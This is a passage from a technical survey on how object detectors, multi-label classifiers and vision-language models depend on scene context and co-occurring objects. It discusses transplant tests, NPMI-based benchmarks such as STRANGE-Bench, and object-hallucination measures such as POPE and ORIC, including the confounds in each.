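These statistics isolate only one cause, partial occlusion, where the pasted object hides part of another. Without it, the share of strongly affected positions drops from 20.6% to 4.5%. Competition between boxes is less likely to explain the remaining cases, although a detector can still draw a box that extends beyond the pasted object.

The pasted objects in every picture have abrupt edges that ordinary photographs lack. Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't paste objects back into their original places to measure the effect of the edges alone, so the pasting may explain some of the missed elephants.

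Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that the main cause was the mixing of an object's features with those of whatever is near it. They tested this on one picture in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the bounding box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat". Replacing the black outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". The visible part of the cat stayed the same throughout, so pixels that aren't part of the cat can affect the label, whether they are inside or outside the box. But random noise doesn't depict any particular scene, and the test covers only one cat.

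The last possible cause is that the detector has learned that elephants don't appear in living rooms. Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't test this separately, which would have required pasting the same elephant, with the same edges, into a scene where elephants are common. They did copy objects to new positions within the same photograph, and similar errors occurred. For example, a detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. These errors therefore don't require an unfamiliar combination of objects. The experiment shows that detectors are fragile, but not how much of that fragility comes from expectations about scenes.

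### Collections of misplaced objects

Real photographs of misplaced objects have no paste marks. In *Context models and out-of-context objects*, Choi, Torralba and Willsky (2012) collected 209 such photographs, including one of a car in a swimming pool. They wanted to find the misplaced object automatically, not to measure how much a detector relies on context. Their program learned from ordinary photographs which objects appear together and which rest on others, then looked for exceptions. When given the correct labels for every object in the picture, it ranked a misplaced object as the most unexpected in 118 of 161 photographs.

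The program was much less reliable when it worked from a detector's output. Most of the context models that Choi and colleagues tried did no better than ranking objects by the detector's confidence. The researchers attribute this partly to the photographers, who often focused on the out-of-place object, which made it easy to detect. A detector could therefore do well on such photographs and still miss out-of-place objects that are small or off to one side.

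Collections of edited images are much larger. In *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) built one with 106,036 COCO images containing transplanted objects of an unlikely kind or size. Recognition was worse for the out-of-context objects than for the others, but only the out-of-context objects had been pasted in, so pasting may explain part of the difference. They also used OCD, a set of 11,155 computer-rendered indoor scenes, some with objects that defy gravity. Rendered scenes don't have the cut edges that pasting can leave, but they aren't photographs.

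Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used inpainting to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO images. Three vision-language models all classified the new object as out of context in 64,879 of these images and as in context in 9,050. The dataset is a poor test of detectors, however, because Yang and colleagues kept an image only if the detector YOLOv8x found the new object, which removes the failures that a tester would want to count. In a check against human labels, YOLOv8x found only 68% of the objects that people judged to be successfully inpainted.

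### Removing a companion instead of adding a stranger

Comparing different photographs with and without a companion object is an unreliable way to measure that object's effect on detection. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested an emergency vehicle detector on several sets of 43 photographs. The detector found 63% of the vehicles in an ordinary set and 83% in a set where every photograph included a building. They concluded that buildings helped, but the vehicles in the second set may have been easier to detect for other reasons.

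Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, avoided this problem by inpainting objects out of the same photograph. Their first model was a multi-label classifier trained on COCO, and they didn't test a box detector. For a picture with a keyboard and a monitor, they made one copy without the keyboard and another without the monitor. The classifier's score for "keyboard" should be higher in the copy that still has the keyboard, but in one example it was 1.99 there and 4.67 in the copy that had only the monitor.

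The classifier got this order wrong in 34% of cases when the researchers counted every case where removing any single companion produced the error. When they averaged the scores over all the companions, it was wrong in 24%. For computer mice, the failure rate on the stricter count was over 90%, although the classifier was otherwise good at recognising them. A wrong order doesn't always mean a wrong answer, because both scores can be high enough for the classifier to report a keyboard. A mouse may also be only a few pixels wide in the small images the researchers used, in which case a nearby computer is reasonable evidence of one.

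Their other model performed semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label. Removing cars noticeably changed how well it labeled the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting damage did not cause these changes, because removing most other kinds of object had little effect on most labels. That is reasonable evidence, but cars stand on roads, so damage from inpainting a car would affect the road more than most other parts of the scene.

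Unedited photographs showed a similar pattern. The overlap between the predicted and true road areas was 0.86 in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without. For sidewalks, the overlap was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. Inpainting artifacts can't explain these gaps, but some of the difference may come from harder scenes in the photographs without cars.

### ContextShift: changing the scene around an object

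In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors by changing the surroundings of COCO objects. In the main test, they took 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object and pasted each object onto 30 new backgrounds, chosen to contain no other detectable objects. They ordered the backgrounds by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often an object appears in a kind of scene compared with chance. NPMI runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (as often as chance) to 1 (always together). Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

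The next table shows the increase in missed objects, and average precision as a fraction of its value on the original photographs. Average precision reflects both missed objects and wrong boxes.

| Detector | Increase in missed objects | Average precision, relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 90% | 0.81 |
| D-FINE | 152% | 0.87 |
| YOLO26M | 159% | 0.93 |
| RF-DETR | 184% | 0.78 |
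| Faster R-CNN | 227% | 0.89 |

The increases are relative to each detector's own misses, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Going from missing 4% of objects to 13% is an increase of about 227%, while going from 20% to 38% is an increase of 90% but adds twice as many misses. YOLO26M works without non-maximum suppression, so the effect can occur without that kind of competition.

Detectors also produced fewer false boxes on the new backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues interpret the increase in misses and the drop in false boxes as suppression, in which the detector fails to propose a box at all. The drop in false boxes is weak evidence for this, because they chose backgrounds with nothing to detect. A more direct test was to count the objects for which a detector proposed at least one well-placed box, even with a very low score.

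| Fit between object and background | Change in objects with a well-placed box | Change in score where a box remained |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Best fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The remaining boxes keep nearly the same scores, which supports the idea that the detector mostly fails by not proposing a box. But the second column excludes objects whose scores fell so low that no box remained, so it understates the loss of confidence.

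The difference between the worst and middle fifths is better evidence of context reliance than the total increase in misses, because objects in both groups were pasted in the same way. The general pattern held across five levels of blending, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing, though the size of the losses changed. The groups could still contain different mixes of objects, since some kinds of object may have few scenes with extreme scores.

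Unedited COCO photographs gave a similar pattern. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the best-fitting fifth. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between usual and unusual companions, which was 5.4 points for the detector Co-DINO. It is less clear why detectors do worse in the most typical scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns of light, size and layout that a pasted object breaks. That can't explain the result for unedited photographs, which have no pasted objects. A simpler possibility there is that typical scenes contain more small, crowded objects, such as the books in a library.

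ContextShift also includes edits within the original scene, in which Zlotnikov and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object and filled the hole by inpainting. Averaged over the five detectors, misses of the edited object rose by 16% when it was moved, 94% when it was rotated and 106% when it was shrunk, and fell by 9% when it was enlarged. Moving an object involves cutting, pasting and inpainting but keeps the scene, so the small effect suggests that pasting alone doesn't explain the much larger losses on new backgrounds. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different photographs.

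### How to run a transplant test

A tester should first paste each object back into its own place with the same cutting and blending. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 objects in the original photographs, 91 after they are pasted back and 70 in unusual scenes. Pasting then accounts for 4 of the 25 lost objects. Like Li's compositing check, this control can understate the losses from pasting, because the seams hardly show in the original scene. Pasting the objects into other scenes where they commonly appear, as in ImageNet-9, gives a better baseline. If the detector finds 86 of them there, the unusual scenes account for 16 of the 25 losses.

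The object's position and size should vary in the same way in usual and unusual scenes. Otherwise, if a detector misses a small elephant in a living room but finds a large one on a savanna, the difference could be due to size rather than the scene. The tester should report the share of positions at which the detector fails, not just whether it fails at the worst one.

Changes in the detection of the other objects need to be counted separately. ContextShift reports results for the edited object alone and for all objects including it, so neither result isolates the others. A tester can match the boxes of the other objects before and after the edit, leave out any that the pasted object covers, and count those that vanish or change label. Pasting a plain patch of the same size and shape in the same place shows how many of these changes would happen without a recognisable object.

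## Measuring co-occurrence bias when an image has several labels

A multi-label classifier should report every object in a photograph, but it can make mistakes with objects that usually appear together. If nearly all the skateboards in its training photographs have riders, it may miss a skateboard lying alone on a pavement, or report a skateboard when the photograph shows only a person. A tester can look for this co-occurrence bias without editing any pictures, because the labels show which photographs contain the skateboard, the person or both.

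Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. They used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with added labels for surroundings such as road and snow. Some objects in it almost never appear alone. When Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the study from scratch in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, they counted 2,180 training photographs of skis with a person and only 29 without one.

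### Finding the biased pairs

To find the pairs most affected, Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the training photographs. On the other 20%, they calculated a ratio for each object *b* and possible companion *z*:

bias(*b*, *z*) = average probability of *b* where *b* appears with *z* / average probability of *b* where *b* appears without *z*

Every photograph in this calculation contains *b*, so a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 1. If the classifier's average probability for "skateboard" were 0.81 in skateboard photographs with people and 0.11 in those without, the ratio would be about 7.4. For each object, the researchers chose the companion with the highest ratio among those that appear in at least 20% of the object's photographs, then kept the 20 objects with the highest ratios. The ratio isn't symmetric, so the probability for "skis" can depend on whether people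 are present even if the probability for "person" doesn't depend on whether skis are.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with their own classifier, they found 18 of the same 20 objects, though sometimes paired with a different co-occurring object. The ratios were much less stable, so the method is better at finding biased objects than at measuring how biased they are. For baseball gloves and people, the ratio fell from 339 in the original study to 31 in the repeat. Only 19 training photographs show a glove without a person, so the 20% used for the calculation would contain about four of them. If the average probability in those four is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio greatly.

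### Accuracy with and without the companion

Singh and colleagues then built two test sets for each pair. One contains the photographs that show the object with its companion, and the other contains those that show the object without it. Both also include all the test photographs that don't show the object, so that the researchers could also count how often a model reported the object when it was absent.

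They scored the classifier by average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are actually in the photographs, and average precision is the average of this share as the classifier lowers its threshold to find more objects. The score is 100 if every photograph with the object ranks above every photograph without it. The table shows six of the 20 pairs, with Kim and colleagues' counts of the test photographs.

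| Object and companion | Photographs together | Photographs apart | Score together | Score apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis, person | 984 | 9 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
| Skateboard, person | 1,068 | 24 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
| Tennis racket, person | 1,180 | 10 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Cup, dining table | 1,449 | 1,514 | 68.1 | 33.0 |
| Clock, building | 835 | 840 | 84.5 | 49.6 |
| Apple, fruit | 208 | 244 | 64.7 | 29.2 |
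| Average of all 20 pairs | | | 66.2 | 24.5 |

Kim and colleagues obtained similar averages of 65.0 and 23.9. For some pairs, much of this difference of about 40 points could come from the number of photographs rather than from context. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that precision depends on how common the object is in the test set, even if the classifier's rates of correct and false reports stay the same.

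This effect can be large for skis. Suppose a classifier doesn't rely on people to recognize skis. It finds 80% of the skis whether or not a person is present, and falsely reports skis in 0.1% of the 39,511 photographs without any, which is about 40 photographs. In the test set with people, it makes about 787 correct reports and 40 false ones, a precision of 95%. In the test set without people, it makes about 7 correct reports and the same 40 false ones, so its precision is 80 points lower, at 15%.

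The last three pairs in the table avoid this problem. Cups, clocks and apples appear slightly more often without their companions than with them, so the number of photographs can't explain why each scores about 35 points lower when its companion is missing. This is good evidence that something else makes these objects harder to recognise in those photographs, but the cause may not be the missing companion itself. A cup on a dining table may be larger and easier to see than a cup elsewhere. Singh and colleagues noticed that skateboards without people appear from more varied viewpoints, and that the classifier's common failures include poorly lit and very small objects.

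Counting missed objects avoids the problem that precision has. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the standard classifier missed 12 of the 24 skateboards without a person and 134 of the 217 microwaves without an oven. Missing half the skateboards is a serious fault, though less severe than a score of 14.8 suggests. To find out how much the person or oven matters, a tester would compare these miss rates with the rates when the person or oven is present.

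Singh and colleagues found stronger evidence that co-occurrence causes part of the gap by changing the training photographs. They kept the number of photographs of each biased object the same but varied the share that showed it without its companion. As this share rose, the classifier got better at recognising objects without their companions. The difficulty of the test photographs can't explain the improvement, because only the training photographs changed. Some of it may still come from seeing more viewpoints in training, since objects without their companions also look different.

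Neither score separates missed objects from false reports. A photograph of a skateboard without a rider lowers the score if it ranks below a photograph of a person without a skateboard. That can happen because the classifier assigns too low a probability of a skateboard to the first photograph or too high a probability to the second. To measure false reports separately, a tester can compare how often the classifier reports a skateboard in photographs that contain a person but no skateboard with how often it does so in photographs that contain neither.

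Researchers still use these two scores. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) evaluates its method on the same 20 biased objects.

### Scoring how usual a companion is

The 20 pairs come from one classifier's weaknesses, which makes them a poor basis for comparing different models. The alternative is to choose pairs from the labels alone, using NPMI, the score that ContextShift used for objects and scenes. For two objects *a* and *b*,

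NPMI(*a*, *b*) = ln[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))] / −ln *p*(*a*, *b*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of images that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. The fraction inside the first logarithm is the rate at which the two objects appear together, divided by the rate expected by chance. Dividing by −ln *p*(*a*, *b*) keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 images. Toasters are in 200 of them, microwaves in 1,500 and both in 60. By chance, they would share 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.015 = 3 images, so they appear together 20 times as often as expected:

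NPMI = ln 20 / −ln 0.0006 ≈ 3.00 / 7.42 ≈ 0.40

Cars are in 12,000 images and share only 2 with toasters, although chance would give 24:

NPMI = ln(2/24) / −ln 0.00002 ≈ −2.48 / 10.82 ≈ −0.23

Negative scores for rare objects can depend on very few images. If toasters and cars appeared together in one image instead of two, their score would be about −0.28. If they never appeared together, the formula would require the logarithm of zero, and the score would be set to −1 by convention.

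Unlike the bias ratio, NPMI is the same in both directions. In the example, 30% of toaster images contain a microwave and only 4% of microwave images contain a toaster, but the pair has a single NPMI score of 0.40. NPMI also doesn't measure whether a model uses the association. It does agree well with human judgment. Gairola and colleagues asked five people to rate how often each of 200 pairs of objects occurs in the same real scene, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI.

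### Usual and unusual companions in real photographs

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola and colleagues used NPMI to test a wide range of recent models. They calculated it for every pair of COCO's 80 object categories, using 117,266 training images. After setting minimums for how many images a pair had to share, they labeled the 20% of co-occurring categories with the highest scores for each category as typical and the 20% with the lowest scores as atypical.

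A test photograph of a toaster goes into the typical group if it shows at least one typical companion of toasters and no atypical one. It goes into the atypical group if it shows at least one atypical companion and no typical one. A model's typicality gap is its score on the typical group minus its score on the atypical group.

There were 3,501 typical photographs and 389 atypical ones. The researchers reduced the typical group to 465 by matching the two groups' numbers in each category as closely as they could. This largely removes the problem that distorted the scores for skis.

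| Model | What it does | Score used | Typicality gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L version | Detects a fixed list of objects | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detects objects named in text | Average precision | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 linear probe | Classifies using features learned without labels | F1 | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 version | Detects a fixed list of objects | Average precision | 9.5 |
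| CLIP | Matches images with text | Average precision | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Matches images with text | Average precision | 11.0 |

The linear probe adds one trained layer to a fixed network. F1 combines precision with the share of objects found. An object counts as reported if its predicted probability is at least 0.5.

CLIP and OpenCLIP didn't learn from COCO's labels, but their performance still differs between groups defined by COCO's co-occurrences. One likely reason is that web photographs share many of the same associations. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) found similar associations between gender and context in COCO and in LAION-2B, the web collection used to train OpenCLIP.

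All the gaps have the same sign, but their sizes are uncertain. Of the 64 categories with atypical photographs, 28 have fewer than three. The gap also changes erratically with the definition of "typical". In another evaluation of the ResNet-50 Co-DINO, the gap was 9.2 points with the top and bottom fifths. It fell to 4.9 points with the top and bottom tenths, although this narrower definition should sharpen the contrast. Three broader definitions gave 3.9, 5.1 and 9.2 points, and the average over all five was 6.5. Gairola and colleagues chose fifths because they cover the most categories, but this choice also gives one of the largest gaps for this detector.

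They also recalculated NPMI from Objects365, another large labelled collection, and used it to regroup the COCO test photographs. The gap fell from 9.2 to 8.1 points for the ResNet-50 Co-DINO and from 6.3 to 5.4 for Grounding DINO. The gaps therefore don't depend entirely on using COCO both to define what is typical and to test the models.

A larger test used photographs from Objects365, with roughly 4,000 in each group. When the NPMI scores were also calculated from Objects365, the ResNet-50 Co-DINO scored 36.0 on the typical group and 31.4 on the atypical one. This gap of 4.6 points is 13% of the typical score, compared with 17% on COCO. The result supports the direction of the COCO finding but suggests a somewhat smaller effect.

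All of these comparisons use different objects in the two groups. A toaster photographed near a car might be in a pile at a garage sale, where it is smaller and partly hidden, while a toaster near a microwave is probably on a kitchen counter. Matching the number of photographs doesn't remove such differences. Erasing the co-occurring object from the same photograph, as Shetty and colleagues did, keeps the remaining object's size and pose fixed, but inpainting can damage the image.

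### Generated scenes with up to five companions

Real photographs also can't show how a model handles pairs of objects that never occur together. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 artificial but realistic scenes. Each has a main object and zero to five other objects, which are either all usual or all unusual alongside it. In scenes with no other objects, only the background varies.

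The researchers made the scenes in five steps:

1. A program chooses the objects using NPMI. Companions must suit, or fail to suit, one another as well as the main object.
2. A language model or a simpler layout program places the objects in a plan, and the plan becomes a caption that names each object and its position.
3. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the scene from the caption. A segmentation program, SAM3, looks for every requested object and outlines it. If any are missing, the generator tries again, up to three times in all.
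4. Grounding DINO checks the picture and rejects it if it finds extra or duplicate objects.
5. SAM3 and another detector, OWLv2, search for remaining extras. If both find one, the researchers either exclude that area from scoring or discard the scene. They also discard scenes with missing objects, then equalise the numbers of usual and unusual scenes.

Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes passed all of these checks. The next table gives scores for the ResNet-50 Co-DINO and for a DINOv3 classifier with all its weights fine-tuned on COCO.

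| Companions | Co-DINO, usual | Co-DINO, unusual | DINOv3, usual | DINOv3, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

Co-DINO's gap rises to about 8 points with two companion objects and stays there through four. The DINOv3 classifier handles crowded scenes well when the objects usually appear together, but its score drops by almost half when they don't. The linear probe, which leaves DINOv3's weights unchanged, has a gap of 10.8 points with no companions, 22.4 with two and 37.2 with four.

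The gap probably widens because each object has more unsuitable neighbours. The scores also count the companions, which are out of place among one another too. More extreme pairings don't explain the change. With one unusual companion, 57.5% of the pairs never occur together in COCO's training images, compared with 43.1% of the pairs between the main object and its companions when there are four.

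With five companions, Co-DINO's gap grows again, to 10.8 points. But those scenes all use the simpler layout program, so the extra companion may not be the cause.

In a separate group of 466 scenes, the paired objects never occur together in the training images, with some exceptions for common objects such as people. Most of these scenes have two companions. Co-DINO scored 83.3 on this group, compared with 79.0 on the other unusual scenes with two companions. About half the pairs in those other scenes also never occur together, which makes the lack of a further drop less surprising.

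### Whether the generated scenes are fair

In photographs, objects with unusual companions may appear smaller, but STRANGE-Bench controls for this fairly well. With one to five companions, the typical object's share of the picture differs by less than one percentage point between usual and unusual scenes. Average positions are also nearly the same. Lone objects are less well matched, because those on natural backgrounds take up 3.0 percentage points more of the picture. That could explain some of the linear probe's 10.8-point gap for lone objects.

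The image generator could still draw unusual combinations badly, because it learned from ordinary photographs. To check this, Gairola and colleagues had people judge whether 330 scenes looked realistic, had an identifiable main object, had correct bounding boxes and were free of unlabelled objects. Scenes passed all four checks in 87.1% of judgements, compared with 95.5% for COCO photographs. When usual and unusual scenes had the same number of accompanying objects, their pass rates differed by at most 1.1 percentage points for an identifiable main object, but by up to 7.8 points for the absence of unlabelled objects.

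The people judged an earlier version of the scenes, before the researchers added the repeat renderings and the second search for extra objects. The current scenes are probably cleaner, but these ratings don't cover them. In a separate test on the earlier version, people recognised the main object almost equally well in ordinary and never-seen combinations of objects, so bad drawing is unlikely to explain DINOv3's large losses.

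Smaller gaps are more sensitive to the choice of image generator. The researchers redrew some of the scenes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which left 67 usual and 67 unusual scenes with three companions. Co-DINO's gap rose from 7.6 points on the original generator's versions to 10.6 on the new ones, while Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. A difference of two or three points between models on STRANGE-Bench may therefore be due more to the images than to the models.

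The automatic checks could also make the gaps too small. A scene enters the benchmark only if SAM3 finds every requested object, so if SAM3 has trouble with objects in unusual combinations, the hardest of those scenes will be missing. Grounding DINO helped select the scenes and is also one of the models tested on them. Scenes in which it detected extra objects were rejected, including any in which the detection was false. Its average gap of 2.4 points over zero to four companion objects is therefore probably somewhat too small.

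### Why the gaps don't rank the models

The 37-point gap for DINOv3 is in F1, and the 8-point gap for Co-DINO is in average precision. These metrics respond differently to the same change in a model's output, so we can't conclude from the gaps that DINOv3 relies on co-occurring objects more than four times as much as Co-DINO does.

Suppose the predicted probability of "skateboard" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in every unusual scene that contains one, but stays below 0.3 in every scene that doesn't. With a threshold of 0.5, all the skateboards in those unusual scenes count as missed, which lowers F1. Average precision remains perfect because the scenes with skateboards still rank above the others. For detectors, average precision also depends on how well the predicted boxes fit the objects.

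The choice of score can greatly change the measured gap. One DINOv3 classifier that Gairola and colleagues trained to reduce the bias had a gap of 3.9 points on COCO photographs by F1, while a similar training run had a gap of 9.2 points by average precision. The researchers compare scores only within a family of models. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that lists the objects in an image as text, had smaller gaps on the generated scenes, and they didn't grow with the number of companion objects. However, its gaps were measured with a third score, an F1 averaged over categories.

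A fairer comparison would give every model the same task, such as classifying each of the 80 objects as present or absent. The tester could set each model's threshold so that all models have the same false positive rate on ordinary photographs, then compare the share of objects each model misses when they appear with objects they usually accompany and with objects they rarely do.

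## Testing vision-language models with objects the scene suggests

A tester can ask a vision-language model about any object by name, whether or not it is in the picture. Models often mention a sink in a kitchen or a stop sign at a crossroads because the scene makes them likely, according to *HII-DPO* (2026). Reporting an object that isn't in the image is called object hallucination. A model that relies on the scene may also miss an object that is present but unexpected, such as a train in an office. A good test asks about both absent objects that the scene suggests and present objects that it doesn't, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always answering no or always answering yes.

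### POPE: asking instead of counting

Researchers used to measure hallucination by having a model describe a picture and counting the absent objects it mentioned. The count depends heavily on the request. LLaVA, an early open model, mentioned an absent object in 32.7% of its short captions but in 62.7% of its "brief descriptions", which were longer, as Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They therefore built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways:

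- Random questions ask about any absent object.
- Popular questions ask about the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- Adversarial questions ask about the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the picture.

Some of the early models could barely tell whether an object was in the image. On questions where the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA answered yes 95% of the time and was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

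Li, Du and colleagues also looked at which objects four early models hallucinated in pictures of dining tables. Between 56% and 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. Much of this apparent effect of co-occurrence could come from a tendency to name common objects, since the ten most common objects in COCO made up 42% to 55% of hallucinations across all pictures.

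The adversarial questions have the same weakness, because an object that is common overall also appears often with almost anything else. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis use a stricter definition based on pointwise mutual information, the unscaled form of NPMI. They call a question misleading if the object is absent but at least two of its five most closely associated objects are present. By this definition, only 1% to 9% of the questions in POPE's three sets are misleading, out of a possible 50%. They also estimate that 8.5% of POPE's labels are wrong or ambiguous, so small differences between models that score around 90% mean little.

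### ORIC: unexpected objects and missing ones

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both kinds of mismatch, with 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones, all using COCO photographs.

To find unexpected objects, they split the objects in each photograph into a larger and a smaller half. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and asked whether each smaller one was likely to be there. Objects for which GPT-5 answered no became candidates. To find suggested but absent objects, they used CLIP to find the most similar other photograph, then picked the absent objects whose names best matched that second photograph.

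GPT-5 answered 78.8% of ORIC's questions correctly, compared with 88.6% of POPE's. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 79.6% and 88.0% on the same benchmarks. These were the newest models tested, but both date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

A more informative comparison changes only how the test's objects are chosen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

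| Model | Present, random | Present, unexpected | Absent, random | Absent, suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 | 74.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 | 68.8 | 97.8 | 81.8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.5 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 53.1 |

GPT-5 hallucinated about 4% of absent objects chosen at random and nearly 16% of absent objects that the scene suggested. The detector Grounding DINO hallucinated almost half of the suggested objects. Its detections counted as a "yes" at a confidence of 0.25 or more, so a higher threshold would have produced fewer hallucinations and more misses.

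Some of the drop for unexpected objects comes from their size, since ORIC draws them from the smaller half of each photograph. Small objects make up 44.8% of ORIC's present objects and 27.6% of POPE's. But GPT-5 also did worse on ORIC within each size class, finding 68% of small objects, 72% of medium ones and 84% of large ones, compared with 78%, 88% and 94% on POPE. With ORIC's mix of sizes, its POPE score for present objects would be

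0.448 × 78.2 + 0.412 × 88.5 + 0.140 × 94.3 ≈ 84.7%

The same calculation for ORIC gives about 72%, which leaves a 13-point gap. However, the size classes are broad, and ORIC's objects may also be harder to see in other ways. GPT-5 could be at a particular disadvantage because it helped select objects that it would not expect.

The questions about absent objects have a different problem, since a wrong yes can have more than one cause. In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a cow in a field and the question is about a sheep. A model may answer yes because sheep are often found in fields, or because it mistook the cow for a sheep. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in six. They judged the mismatch strong in 169 of the rest and borderline in the other 125.

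### Subtracting the habit of saying yes

A model may hallucinate a keyboard because it sees a monitor and a mouse, or because it says yes to most questions. Mohammad and Younis separate these explanations with a measure that needs only 100 labelled photographs:

1. They erase every labelled example of an object by inpainting and leave its usual companions in place.
2. They ask the model whether the erased object is there and record the probability it gives to the wrong answer, "yes".
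3. They ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture and again record the probability of "yes".
4. They subtract the second probability from the first and average over the photographs.

context reliance = P(yes to the erased object) − P(yes to an unrelated absent object)

Suppose model A gives "yes" an average probability of 0.45 for erased keyboards and 0.05 for giraffes in the same pictures. Its context reliance is the difference, 0.40. If model B's averages are 0.50 and 0.40, it hallucinates more keyboards, but its context reliance is only 0.10 because its probability of "yes" is almost as high for giraffes.

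Both questions use the same edited picture, so any general effect of the editing on the model's answers largely cancels out. Traces of the erased object still have an effect, but the earlier check with a detector showed that they hardly change how the models rank.

Because context reliance is calculated by subtraction, a model that answers yes to every question scores zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the model's ordinary error rate. The unrelated object is also not a neutral control, because an office scene makes a giraffe less likely as well as making a keyboard more likely, and the measure combines the two effects.

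An erased object can also be implied by something more specific than the scene. *ReactBench* (2026) distinguishes objects that complete a visible whole, objects that someone's action requires (such as the racket of a tennis player in mid-swing), and objects that usually appear in such a scene. It uses a language model to sort the hallucinations, but instructs that model to assume that co-occurrence caused them. The sorting therefore can't reveal hallucinations actually caused by traces of the inpainting. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes an essential part of an object instead of the whole object, and models often report the missing part as visible.

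### What the measure predicts

A model that makes few errors on ordinary questions can still hallucinate objects that the scene suggests. Mohammad and Younis ranked 18 models by their error on questions about random objects and by how often they hallucinated absent objects that the scene suggests. The two rankings were almost unrelated (Spearman's rank correlation of −0.15). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3, so a modest relationship is possible but a close one is unlikely.

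The two rankings are also based on different mistakes, since error on random objects includes misses while hallucination includes only false reports. A model that often answers no will miss more objects and hallucinate fewer, which makes the rankings differ more even if context has no effect.

Context reliance was a much better guide to hallucination. Across the same 18 models, it had a correlation of 0.78 with hallucination rates on 558 questions about suggested but absent objects in unedited COCO photographs. The correlation for the habit of saying yes, measured on unrelated objects, was only 0.53. After the researchers subtracted that habit from the hallucination rates, the correlation with context reliance rose to 0.86. These photographs had no inpainting, so the measure reflects more than trouble with edited pictures. However, the researchers used these 18 models to design their method,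 so the result may look somewhat better than it would for new models.

The result was weaker on DASH-B, a set of web photographs that other researchers had collected because they make models hallucinate. Across 30 models, context reliance correlated with false reports at 0.59, while the tendency to say yes correlated more strongly, at 0.70. For nine models not used in the design, the correlation with context reliance was 0.80, but context reliance added no predictive power after accounting for the tendency to say yes.

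### Choosing a model for misleading questions

Mohammad and Younis use the measure to choose a model for a particular job. A program that checks building sites for safety equipment, for example, will often get questions about objects that ought to be there but aren't. For scene context, their score is

predicted error = ordinary error + context reliance × share of misleading questions

The researchers measure the ordinary error using questions about objects that are present and unrelated objects that are absent. They measure a detector's error rates on 650 to 1,200 labelled examples, then use the detector to estimate the share of misleading questions from the new photographs. The candidate models don't have to run on the new photographs.

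Which model scores best depends on the share of misleading questions. InternVL3-14B, which had the lowest ordinary error of 21 candidates, scored best when misleading questions were rare. Qwen3-VL-2B scored best when their share was between 23% and 35%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored best above 35%.

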